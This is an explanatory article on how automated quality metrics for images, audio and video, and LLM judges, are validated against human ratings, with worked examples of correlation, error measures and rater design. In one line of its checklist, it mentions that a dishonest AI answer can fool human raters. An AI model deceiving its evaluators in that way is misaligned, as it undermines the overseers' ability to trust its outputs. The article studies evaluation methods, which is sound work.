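# What the Validation of Image and Audio Quality Metrics Teaches about Trusting Automated Evaluators

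## Automated quality scores and the human ratings they replace

*Wavenet based low rate speech coding* (Kleijn, Lim and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that compresses speech to 2.4 kilobits per second. The program scored 2.9 on POLQA, a standard automated measure of speech quality, the same as an older compressor called MELP. But 21 listeners put MELP in a clearly worse group than the new program, which they grouped with a system that uses almost ten times as much data and scored 4.6 on POLQA.

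POLQA compares the processed speech with the original recording. The new program generates speech from a compact description of the voice, so its timing and waveform differ from the original even where the result sounds good. Kleijn and colleagues were not surprised by the mismatch.

POLQA is an automated evaluator, a program that scores outputs in place of people. Engineers have built automated evaluators of images, video and sound for decades, and call them "quality metrics". More recently, AI developers have begun using language models to grade the answers of other language models. Both fields need validation, which means checking whether the scores support the conclusions people want to draw from them. This is usually done by comparing the scores with ratings from human viewers, listeners or readers, known as the reference ratings.

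### Why engineers replace people

In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) regarded human judgement as the only correct measure of quality for images that people will view, but "usually too inconvenient, time-consuming and expensive" to use. A proper test needs a panel of people and several ratings of every item. Each item's average rating is its mean opinion score (MOS), usually on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

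Language models now cost far less than human raters. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that three human raters cost about $0.60 per item, while a GPT-6-astra judge costs about $0.017 and answers in two seconds. The human figure assumes one minute per rater at $12 an hour and excludes recruitment and training. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 3,800 labels cost $316 from people and $4.10 from GPT-5.2.

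Some applications cannot use human raters at all. Wang and colleagues give the example of a video server that monitors picture quality to decide how to allocate its streaming capacity.

The other attraction of automated scores is repeatability, since a formula gives every laboratory the same number for the same file. According to Aalto University's textbook chapter *Objective estimators for perceptual quality*, two listening tests in a row rarely give exactly the same result, even with many expert listeners. If two laboratories disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or their listeners may have differed.

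Engineers who use an automated metric get an estimate of people's ratings instead of a measurement. Most metrics of perceived quality predict the average rating, so their scores don't show how much listeners would disagree. A metric also cannot account for kinds of damage that its designers didn't anticipate, and developers can introduce such damage by accident. *The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) showed this with a speech enhancement model trained to maximise PESQ, POLQA's predecessor, which listeners rated worst.

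### Three families of metric

A full-reference metric, such as PESQ or POLQA, needs the original as well as the item it scores. This suits compression and transmission, where the aim is to preserve the original and it is available, but it suits other tasks less well. Manocha, Jin and Finkelstein (2022), in *Audio Similarity is Unreliable as a Proxy for Audio Quality*, trained the same noise-removal network on two collections of speech. The two versions scored 3.13 and 2.16 on PESQ, while listeners rated them 4.02 and 4.10. Researchers sometimes report PESQ gains of about 0.1 as progress, so a gap of almost a full point in the wrong direction is a large error. The first version probably scored higher on PESQ because it was trained on the collection that also supplied the test recordings, and so matched their acoustics.

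A no-reference metric scores an item without comparing it to an original. DNSMOS, a no-reference metric for speech, ranked the two versions in the same order as the listeners did. No-reference metrics for images and video have a poorer record. Their developers report correlations with human ratings of 0.66 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, a US government laboratory, reports independent measurements of 0.0 to 0.63 on its page *Video Quality Research on No Reference Metrics*. The task is hard partly because people's ratings of a photograph reflect composition and camera work as well as compression damage, and a metric can't easily separate these without the original.

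Generated images have no original to be compared with, and developers want to know whether the output as a whole is realistic and varied. A distributional metric compares a set of generated items with a set of real ones. The best-known example, the Fréchet Inception Distance (2017), passes both sets of images through an image-recognition network and measures the distance between the resulting statistics. Lower scores are better. Because the metric gives one score for the whole set, it cannot identify a single bad image.

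### Equal pixel error, different pictures

The simplest full-reference metrics for images subtract one picture from the other. If xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the original, yᵢ its brightness in the copy, and N the number of pixels, the mean squared error (MSE) and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) are:

MSE = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(L² / MSE)

L is the range of possible pixel values, which is 255 for an ordinary 8-bit image. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller error.

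Suppose a strip of four pixels brightens steadily, with values of 100, 120, 140 and 160. In one copy, every pixel is 20 higher. In another, the first and third pixels are 20 higher and the second and fourth are 20 lower. Every pixel in both copies is off by 20, so both have an MSE of 400 and a PSNR of 10 × log₁₀(65,025 / 400), or about 22.1 decibels.

| Strip | Pixel values | MSE | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
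| Original | 100, 120, 140, 160 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Brighter copy | 120, 140, 160, 180 | 400 | 22.1 dB | 0.99 |
| Jagged copy | 120, 100, 160, 140 | 400 | 22.1 dB | 0.62 |

The brighter copy is still a smooth ramp, but the jagged copy has lost the pattern. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, made the same two changes to a photograph. Both copies have an MSE of 400, but the one with random signs looks far worse. They attribute the failure to MSE's assumptions that quality doesn't depend on the order of the pixels, the sign of each error or the relation between the error and the picture, and that every pixel matters equally. None of these assumptions holds for human vision. For example, the same noise that looks severe on a smooth face can be almost invisible on a patterned surface.

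The best-known response is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2004. It compares small windows of the two images on their average brightness, their contrast, and their structure, meaning the pattern that remains after brightness and contrast have been taken out. For a window with mean m₁ and variance v₁ in the original, m₂ and v₂ in the copy, and covariance c between them, the usual form is:

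SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + C₁)(v₁ + v₂ + C₂))

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable when the other terms are near zero. An image's score is the average over all its windows, and identical images score 1. If the strip is treated as a single window, only the brightness term lowers the brighter copy's score, and the effect is small. The covariance term lowers the jagged copy's score much more. For the photograph, the two scores were 0.982 and 0.403.

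Wang and colleagues tested SSIM against human ratings of 344 images compressed with JPEG or JPEG2000, and it beat PSNR and the other metrics on every criterion. SSIM can be less reliable for other kinds of changes. In a set of Einstein portraits that Wang and Bovik prepared, a small sideways shift barely affects perceived quality but lowers SSIM to 0.404, while a visibly damaged JPEG copy scores 0.580.

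### Language models as judges

An open question to a chatbot can have many good answers, and word-by-word similarity to a reference answer is a poor guide to which is better. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied asking a strong language model instead, which they called "LLM-as-a-judge". An LLM judge is a language model instructed to score, compare or classify the outputs of AI systems. The judge consists of the model version, the prompt, the rubric (the written marking criteria) and any threshold.

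Researchers sometimes change these parts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how several papers used SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, comparing five summaries at a time. Later papers asked LLM judges for scores from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, usually for one summary at a time, and one paper did not define fluency. The level of agreement between a judge and human raters in one of these set-ups may not hold in another.

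A judge model can score each answer on its own. These scores are easy to collect, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. The judge can instead compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. This detects small differences better, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 systems to 4,950 for 100.

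The remaining form is a yes/no decision on a specific criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used it to check the AI summaries Google shows above its search results for health questions. Physicians had written the criteria for an existing benchmark, HealthBench. One gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another takes away 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 decided whether each summary met each criterion, making 41,180 decisions, far too many to make by hand. On a sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement).

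Like a quality metric, a language model acting as a judge can work with or without a reference. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

### Reliability and validity

An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same answer twice, and valid if that answer is right. Chehbouni and colleagues, who take the terms from measurement theory in the social sciences, connect reliability with random error and validity with systematic error. PSNR has no random error, so its result for the two strips above is the same on every computer, but that result is wrong if the aim is to predict how the strips look.

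LLM judges can change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's figure to 77.5%, but the researchers cautioned that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate.

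*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two properties separately on seven more recent judges, which had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. When an edit changed only the wording or layout, the verdict correctly stayed the same 94.5% of the time. When an edit changed the claim itself, for instance from "may improve performance" in one river basin to improving it in all basins, the verdict should have changed but did so only 31.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues compare a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which would pass any test of consistency.

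An automated evaluator's measured agreement with humans also depends on who gives the human ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares one set of LLM scores for 1,600 SummEval summaries with ratings from two panels. The correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. The experts had an extra round to settle disagreements and the crowdworkers did not, so the gap does not show that the crowdworkers were less skilled. A claim that an evaluator agrees with humans is therefore incomplete without a description of the raters and how they gave their ratings.

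### From telephone tests to LLM judges

Telephone engineers standardised listening tests in which people rate short recordings, then wrote programs to predict the average rating. One of these programs, PESQ, became an international standard in 2001. Television engineers formed the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), whose first large validation exercise found most of the candidate metrics statistically equivalent to plain PSNR. The image metric SSIM followed in 2004. POLQA later replaced PESQ as the official standard for speech, but de Oliveira and colleagues note that speech enhancement researchers still usually use PESQ. Aalto University blames the price of POLQA licences. The rise of image generators led to the Fréchet Inception Distance in 2017. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with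 each other. People now also use LLM judges to label data and train models.

Engineers learned how to check such scores partly from the cases where they failed. The checks run roughly in this order:

1. Collect human ratings to test the evaluator against.
2. Measure how well its scores agree with them.
3. Turn that agreement into error rates, and use these to correct results.
4. Test the evaluator on data its developers have not seen, against a simple baseline.
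5. Repeat the test when a new kind of system appears.
6. Check each component of the score separately.
7. Change the outputs on purpose to find out what the score responds to.
8. Test the score again once developers begin to optimise systems against it.
9. For judges of harm, honesty and misaligned behaviour, find evidence beyond human impressions, since a dishonest answer can fool the raters as well.

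## Collecting human ratings to test an evaluator against

Reference ratings depend on who the raters are, what they see or hear, and which answers they may give. Telephone and television engineers settled most of these choices through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that publishes test methods as numbered recommendations. P.800 covers telephone speech, P.808 covers crowdsourced speech tests, P.910 covers video, and BT.500 covers television pictures. ITU first issued BT.500 in 1974, and *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) is its fifteenth revision.

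### What raters see and what they answer

In absolute category rating (ACR), people judge one item at a time, without the original for comparison, and pick one of five categories from "excellent" to "bad". The average rating is the MOS. The method is quick and close to ordinary use, since people on a telephone call don't hear the undamaged voice first. It is also the standard scale for video under P.910, which has had a new edition since July 2026, according to the software company Fora Soft. However, raters may mark down a clip for gloomy lighting that was already in the original.

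Double-stimulus methods show viewers the original as well as the processed copy. ITU's *Methodology for the subjective assessment of the quality of television pictures* (2012) recommends two of them. In the impairment-scale method, viewers see the original first, then the copy, and rate how annoying the damage is. In the double-stimulus continuous quality-scale method (DSCQS), they rate both versions from 0 to 100, and the analyst subtracts the copy's rating from the original's. If a bright scene scores 80 before compression and 65 after, and a gloomy one scores 60 and 45, the difference is 15 points for both. The subtraction removes the viewers' opinion of the scene itself. VQEG's *Subjective Test Plan* (1999) chose DSCQS partly because the other clips in a session influence its results least.

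For audio of intermediate quality, ITU (2015) recommends a method called MUSHRA, short for "multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". A listener gets the original, clearly labelled, and rates several unlabelled versions from 0 to 100. These include the processed versions being tested, a second copy of the original (the hidden reference), and one or more deliberately degraded versions (the anchors), typically the same recording with its high frequencies removed. A careful listener should rate the hidden reference near 100, so the organisers can spot those who aren't listening carefully. The anchors give all listeners the same example of poor sound.

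In a pairwise test, people choose the better of two items. In some versions, they can also declare a tie or rate how large the difference is, for example on a scale from −3 to 3. All versions compare the items only with each other, so the better one may still be bad.

Researchers sometimes test whether people can tell generated images from photographs. Raters see a mixture of real and generated images and must label each one real or fake. If half the images are real, an error rate near 50% means that people cannot tell the difference. The mixture must include real images because otherwise a rater who calls everything fake would get a perfect score. In a balanced mixture, that rater is wrong half the time. The later section on the Fréchet Inception Distance draws on a study of image realism with 207,000 responses.

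| Design | What raters get | What they answer | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute category rating | One item | One of five categories | Overall quality, including the content |
| DSCQS | The original and a processed copy | A rating from 0 to 100 for each | Quality lost in processing |
| MUSHRA | The original, several versions, a hidden reference and anchors | A rating from 0 to 100 for each version | Quality of each version beside the original and the others |
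| Pairwise choice | Two items | The better one, or sometimes a tie | Preference |
| Real or fake | One real or generated item | "Real" or "fake" | Whether people can tell the difference |

The rating test should match the evaluator's purpose. PSNR, for example, only measures how much an image differs from its original, so it cannot predict complaints about the original's lighting in an ACR test. Real-or-fake answers would be unsuitable for testing an evaluator that checks whether an image matches its caption, because raters would accept a flawless photograph of the wrong animal as real.

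### How many raters

BT.500 recommends 15 raters and P.913, another ITU recommendation for video, recommends 24. *Confidence Intervals for Subjective Tests and Objective Metrics* (Pinson, 2020) examines how well panels of these sizes can distinguish between items, using 433,398 individual ratings from 60 tests of images, video and speech. Pinson applied a standard significance test to pairs of items that the same people had rated, and calculated how far apart two MOS values must be before about 95% of such pairs are significantly different.

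In a well-run laboratory test with 24 raters, two clips' scores had to differ by 0.5 on the five-point scale to establish that one clip was better. Pinson drew smaller groups of raters at random from 16 video tests, and the required difference grew to 0.7 with 15 raters, 1.1 with nine and 1.5 with six. A developer who asks six colleagues may therefore be unable to establish that a clip scoring 4 is better than one scoring 3.

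Careful test design also matters. Field studies, which used less controlled material such as photographs from commercial cameras, needed a gap of about 0.7, while laboratory studies needed 0.5. In an experiment repeated at ten sites, ratings from 35 people in a public place such as a cafeteria were about as precise as ratings from 24 people in a laboratory. For synthetic voices, *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) cites a reanalysis of a 2013 contest in which the set of significant differences became stable only at 30 listeners.

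Speech researchers often collect only 8 to 12 ratings per file. This is enough for their purposes because they usually want to know about a condition, such as a particular compression program at a particular data rate, and different sentences processed by the same program tend to get similar scores. In one collection that Pinson used, each file has 8 ratings but each condition has 192, so the average rating is much more precise for a condition than for a single file. Even a perfect metric would therefore disagree somewhat with the average ratings of single files.

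### Screening raters and using crowds

Some raters misunderstand the task, have poor headphones or click at random. MUSHRA organisers can check for such raters with the hidden reference. The most common rule, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, is to drop anyone who rates the reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items. ITU's P.910 recommendation, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), includes a method that uses correlation to find raters whose scores don't rise and fall with everyone else's.

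Failing to recognise the hidden reference is good evidence of a problem, because the right answer is known. Disagreeing with the group is weaker evidence, because the rater may be careless or may have noticed something the others missed. Removing raters who disagree makes the remaining ratings look more consistent, whether or not those raters were wrong.

Screening matters most in crowdsourced tests, where people take part at home on their own equipment. *Design Choices and Effective Evaluation of Modern Speech and Audio Codecs* (Pia, 2026) describes a comparison at Fraunhofer IIS, a German audio research institute, using English speech compressed by older programs and by newer ones based on neural networks. In the laboratory, 29 listeners, mostly native German speakers, compared each processed recording with the original under P.800. Another 34 people, who were not screened, took an online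 version under P.808.

The online results had obvious faults. The untouched original scored below 4 out of 5, and some compressed versions scored higher. The crowd used only part of the scale, so its scores were close together. The correlation between the two sets of results was still 0.93, because both groups put the recordings in a similar order. But the scores differed by an average of 0.57 points, which a developer who looked only at the correlation would have missed.

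To guard against unreliable ratings, researchers can check each listener's headphones and surroundings before the test. During the test, they can include trap questions that tell listeners to select a particular rating, and recordings of known quality to see whether the ratings make sense. Afterwards, they can remove listeners who gave the original and the worst anchor (a deliberately degraded recording) ratings that were too close together, or who ranked anchors with increasing amounts of noise in the wrong order.

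Pia found standard screening ineffective, but combining the recordings of known quality with the two checks made afterwards did work. Only 14 crowd listeners passed, but the average difference from the laboratory results fell to 0.23 and the correlation rose to 0.97. Pia estimates that a crowd test with about three times as many listeners would still cost less than a laboratory test. This evidence comes from a single test, so the filters need to be tried on other material before anyone relies on them to replace a laboratory.

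### A score depends on the rest of the test

Even a well-screened panel doesn't produce a fixed number for each item. In one set of photographs that Pinson used, the better pictures scored about 0.2 points higher on a 4K monitor than on an ordinary high-definition one. If two laboratories run the same test, Pinson expects the order of the items and the relative distances between them to repeat, but not the MOS values themselves. (Even the order of two items sometimes differs between laboratories.)

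The other items in the test can have a much larger effect. People tend to use the whole scale whatever the quality of what they hear, which researchers call range-equalising bias. Cooper and Yamagishi measured it with recordings from 187 sources, mostly text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems from more than a decade of research, with a few of natural speech. An earlier test had collected ratings of all 187 together.

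The researchers kept the better-rated half, 93 sources, and ran a new test with only those. They repeated this with 46, 23 and finally 11 sources. The four tests had 200 new listeners in total, each taking part in only one. Everyone used the same five-point scale, from "very bad" to "very good".

In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 sources. When listeners heard only those 11, many gave 1s to the worst of them. One synthetic voice from a 2011 contest scored 0.89 points below its original score in the 23-source test and 1.28 points below it in the 11-source test. Listeners still chose high ratings more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

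The narrower tests also revealed differences that the wide one had hidden:

| Test | Ratings per source | Significant differences among the top 11 (of 55 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 187 sources | 304 | 2 |
| 93 sources | 128 | 11 |
| 46 sources | 256 | 17 |
| 23 sources | 384 | 25 |
| 11 sources | 384 | 25 |

The narrower range of quality is the most likely reason. More ratings cannot be the whole explanation, since the 93-source test had fewer than half as many ratings per source as the original and still found more differences. The change of listeners may have contributed, because Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the full 187-source test with the new group. But the 2011 voice's score fell by a further 0.39 points between the last two tests, which both used new listeners.

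A system's mean opinion score (MOS) can fall when it is tested alongside better competitors, which can distort comparisons across years. Tacotron 2, a speech synthesis system, scored 4.53 in its original paper in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The studies used different listeners, sentences and training data, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from better competitors. But because scores vary this much between tests, a published MOS of 4.5 is a poor target for a new system in a new test.

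Anchors help, but they don't remove the problem. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment on MUSHRA in which the scores changed with the proportion of good and bad recordings, even though the anchors stayed the same.

Collecting ratings for a wide range of systems makes it easy to check that an evaluator can tell good from terrible, but it leaves few reliable differences among the best systems, which are usually the ones developers want to compare. A narrow range brings out those differences but also makes them look larger than they would in a broader test. Combining ratings from two tests as if a 3 meant the same in both adds errors that no evaluator could predict.

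### From listening panels to labels for LLM judges

The same choices arise when people rate text. If SummEval's raters stretched their scale to fit the five summaries in front of them, a judge that sees one summary at a time lacks the information needed to reproduce their scores.

Panels for text are also much smaller than those for video. SummEval has three expert ratings per summary, and even three can be expensive. Several recent collections of human feedback have just one label per item, as Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation*. One label per item can be enough to compare two systems over many items if people overwhelmingly prefer one of them, for the same reason that speech researchers can manage with eight ratings per file. But one label is a weak basis for deciding whether a judge was right about a particular answer.

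SummEval also shows why consistency among raters doesn't prove that their ratings are good. An LLM judge's scores matched the experts' but not the crowdworkers', and careless rating doesn't seem to explain the difference. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* found that each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The crowdworkers reached 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The experts started lower, at 0.41, and rose to 0.71 only after a second round in which they could see one another's scores. That round may have corrected mistakes or led experts to defer to their colleagues, and the higher alpha doesn't show which.

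The crowdworkers' scores were consistent but depended little on which of the 16 systems wrote the summary. The system explained about 1% of the variation in their scores, no more than chance would produce, while the source article explained 11% to 16%. Among the experts, the system explained 18% to 34%. Ratings like the crowdworkers' therefore can't test whether a judge can rank systems, and screening for agreement within the group would not have caught this. Anyone with ratings of several systems on several articles can do the same calculation before using them.

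### When more than one rating is reasonable

Listeners who rate a telephone call can differ in taste, but they can choose a score in the middle of the scale. Many questions for LLM judges allow only "yes" or "no", even though either could be correct for some of the answers being judged.

Raters who must choose a single label can appear to disagree even when they share the same view. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a poem, and it replies, "Well, it is certainly a poem." Ten people must decide whether the reply is rude. All ten think it could be a friendly joke or an insult, so either label is reasonable, but the form accepts only one. Seven give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and choose "no", and three choose "yes", so 21 of the 45 possible pairs of raters have different labels.

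Two LLM judges then label it. Judge A would accept either label but picks "yes" when forced to choose. Judge B would accept only "no".

| | Reasonable labels | Forced label | Matches the majority label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten raters | Yes and no | No (7 of 10) | |
| Judge A | Yes and no | Yes | No |
| Judge B | No | No | Yes |

The standard comparison counts judge A as wrong and judge B as right, although judge A shares the raters' view. Judge B will let this reply through even if the chatbot's developer wants to block any reply that people could reasonably find rude.

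Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this condition rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They propose asking each rater for a response set, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable. Each label in the list of options is then coded 1 if the rater accepts it and 0 if the rater rejects it. In the order (yes, no), the ten people and judge A all give (1, 1), while judge B gives (0, 1). The squared distance from the raters is 0 for judge A and (1 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 1 for judge B, so judge A, the better judge, now ranks first.

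Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. They chose one judge by its agreement with forced labels and another by its agreement with response sets, then compared how well the two did tasks that people use judges for, such as filtering out bad content and estimating how common it is. The judges chosen with forced labels performed up to 31% worse.

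An earlier version of the paper, with eight models, helps explain how the loss arises. For cases where a model had to pick one label and chose the negative, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often it would also have accepted the positive one. When the models judged the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% for one model to 53% for another. Forced labels mix up these habits with real differences of opinion. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

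The existing collections of human ratings contained only forced labels, so the researchers simulated the response sets that people might have given, under a range of assumptions. When they assumed that people rarely saw a second label as reasonable, the best measures based on forced labels did almost as well as response sets. How much response sets help in practice depends on how often real raters would select more than one label.

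The simplest remedy is to write instructions that settle doubtful cases, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or telling raters to choose "yes" if any reasonable reader could take offence. Where forced labels already exist, the researchers suggest collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample and using them to adjust the remaining labels. In their simulations, 100 items were enough to come close to the result with full response sets. Selecting all the reasonable labels may take raters longer and so cost more.

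### How disagreement between raters can flatter a judge

Forced labels can make a good judge look bad. Disagreement among raters can also make a poor judge look good.

If two people label an answer and one says "yes" while the other says "no", their agreement with each other is 0%. A coin toss will always match one of them, so its average agreement with the pair is 50%. On this item, the coin appears to agree with people better than people agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues simulated this with random labels and found that the effect grew with the share of disputed items.

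They then looked for it in real data, including MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, five people had decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Elangovan and colleagues sampled its answer 20 times for each pair and compared its most common answer with the people's most common answer. These are the values of Krippendorff's alpha:

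| Items | Share of items | Between people | Between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The rows for disputed and clear items show that the judge looks much better than people on the disputed items but does worse on the clear ones. These differences offset each other in the first row, which suggests that the judge is as good as a person. Part of the judge's advantage on disputed items comes from comparing it with a majority, which is steadier than any single rater.

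The figure of 1.00 needs some care too. Elangovan and colleagues selected those items because all five people agreed, so human agreement had to be perfect, and a sixth person would not have matched the others every time. A more direct measure of the judge is that it gave a different answer from five unanimous people on 11% of these items. Those are the cases to read first, since the judge is probably wrong in most of them. (Unanimity means less for questions that raters cannot answer from what they see, such as whether a chatbot is being honest.)

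Ratings on a scale showed the same pattern. For the coherence of SummEval summaries, another judge, Mistral Large, came close to human agreement overall, at 0.49 against 0.55, but its figure was only 0.35 on the 12% of summaries where all three experts gave the same score. One reason was that the judge almost never gave a 5 and never gave a 1, while the experts' median score was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. People usually agree most at the ends of a scale, so the judge rarely used the ratings where the human evidence was strongest.

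Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's results separately for items with high and low human agreement. This requires several ratings per item and a published collection that includes each rater's answers, not only the average or majority label.

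## Measuring how well scores agree with people

One number is rarely enough to summarise how closely an evaluator's scores match human ratings. Pia's unscreened online listeners, for example, put the recordings in much the same order as the laboratory panel but gave them different scores. Automated scores can likewise correlate strongly with human ratings but have large errors, or correlate weakly but have small errors.

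### Correlation and error

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For human ratings x and scores y:

r = covariance(x, y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points on a plot of scores against ratings lie exactly on a rising line, and about 0 if the scores have no linear relation to the ratings. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the items, so only their order matters. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical distance between score and rating. It is the square root of the MSE, calculated from ratings and scores instead of pixels.

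Suppose people give five clips average ratings of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and three metrics score the same clips:

| Metric | Scores | Pearson | Spearman | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uneven | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 4.0 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Close | 2.5, 2.0, 3.5, 3.0, 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The strict metric scores every clip one point too low, which gives it the largest error but leaves both correlations perfect. It would be the best choice for ranking the clips. The close metric is better for rejecting clips below 3, because it makes no mistakes at that threshold, while the strict metric would reject two acceptable clips.

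An LLM judge can grade more strictly than people do and still correlate well with them. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports the average size of the judge's errors as well as its correlations with human graders. It checks pass/fail agreement separately, since a judge's grades can follow the human grades closely and still fall on the other side of the pass mark.

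RMSE treats the human average as exact. Two other measures allow for its uncertainty, using the 95% confidence interval, a margin around each average rating that shrinks as more people rate the item. The outlier ratio is the share of items for which the metric's error is larger than this margin. The epsilon-insensitive RMSE, or RMSE*, counts only the part of each error that exceeds it:

counted error = max(0, |human average − score| − margin)

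If a clip's rating is 3.5 ± 0.3 and a metric scores it 4.0, the clip is an outlier, and the 0.2 beyond the margin counts as error. With fewer raters, the margin might be 0.6, and the same score would count as correct. A small panel can therefore make a metric look better on both measures. The outlier ratio also doesn't reflect the size of an error, so an error of 0.4 counts as much as an error of 3.

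### The ITU procedure

The ITU's standard procedure for these comparisons is P.1401, *Methods, metrics and procedures for statistical evaluation, qualification and comparison* (current edition 2020), which applies to speech, video and other media. The analyst prepares and cleans the test data, fits each metric's scores to the human scale, and calculates the RMSE, outlier ratio and Pearson correlation. The analyst then uses significance tests to find which differences between metrics could be due to chance. Finally, the analyst combines the results from several listening or viewing tests and looks at each metric's worst cases as well as its overall performance.

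The fitting step is necessary because panels use the scale differently, as the range-equalising experiments showed. The analyst usually fits a curve of this form:

fitted score = a + b × score + c × score² + d × score³

A computer chooses a, b, c and d to minimize the RMSE while keeping the curve monotonic, meaning that a higher score always gives a higher fitted score. This condition keeps the items in the same order, so the Spearman correlation stays the same, but the Pearson correlation may change if the fit straightens a curved relationship.

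Fitting would reduce the strict metric's RMSE from 1 to 0 by adding a point to every score. That is fair if the human panel was unusually generous. But if the metric is too strict, its users will still get scores that are a point too low, and the fitted RMSE will not reflect this error.

*Subjective quality evaluation of personalized own voice reconstruction systems* (2025) tested metrics on recordings of people's own voices from in-ear microphones. The metric SCOREQ was an extreme case. Its RMSE on a 100-point scale was 49.2 before fitting and 18.6 after, and its correlation with the ratings was only 0.46. The fitted RMSE and the correlation imply that giving every recording the average rating would have produced an error of about 21, so even the fitted scores were only slightly better than using no metric.

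Fitting can also change which metric wins. *ConferencingSpeech 2022 Challenge* (Yi, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports a contest for no-reference metrics of speech quality in online meetings. Eighteen teams entered, and the organisers added two baseline metrics. The contest used three collections of clips and ranked the entries by RMSE after fitting. On PSTN, a collection of telephone calls, the winner had a fitted RMSE of 0.237, but its unfitted RMSE of 0.462 was the twelfth lowest of the 20.

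That win on PSTN meant little anyway, because Yi and colleagues found no significant difference in fitted RMSE among the top nine metrics. P.1401 has tests for differences in RMSE, outlier ratio and correlation. For correlations, as *Perceived Audiovisual Quality Modelling* (2018) explains, it uses the Fisher transformation:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The analyst divides the difference between two z values by √(2 / (N − 3)), where N is the number of items, and a result above about 1.96 is significant. With 100 clips, correlations of 0.89 and 0.82 give 1.85, so the gap of 0.07 could be due to chance. The formula assumes that the two correlations were measured on separate sets of clips. Metrics tested on the same clips often make similar errors, which can cause the test to miss real differences.

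Comparing more metrics also produces more false differences. Twenty metrics form 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold nine or ten pairs would appear to differ even if all the metrics were equally good. P.1401 has a separate procedure for multiple comparisons.

### Why the range of quality matters

A correlation depends on the items in the test as well as on the metric. Suppose that a metric's score equals an item's true quality plus a random error, and that the error is unrelated to the quality. Then:

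r = s / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of true quality and e is the standard deviation of the error. The same metric, with the same errors, can produce very different correlations:

| Test | Spread of quality (s) | Error (e) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items, from terrible to excellent | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Single items of similar quality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Similar systems, 100 items each, independent errors | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
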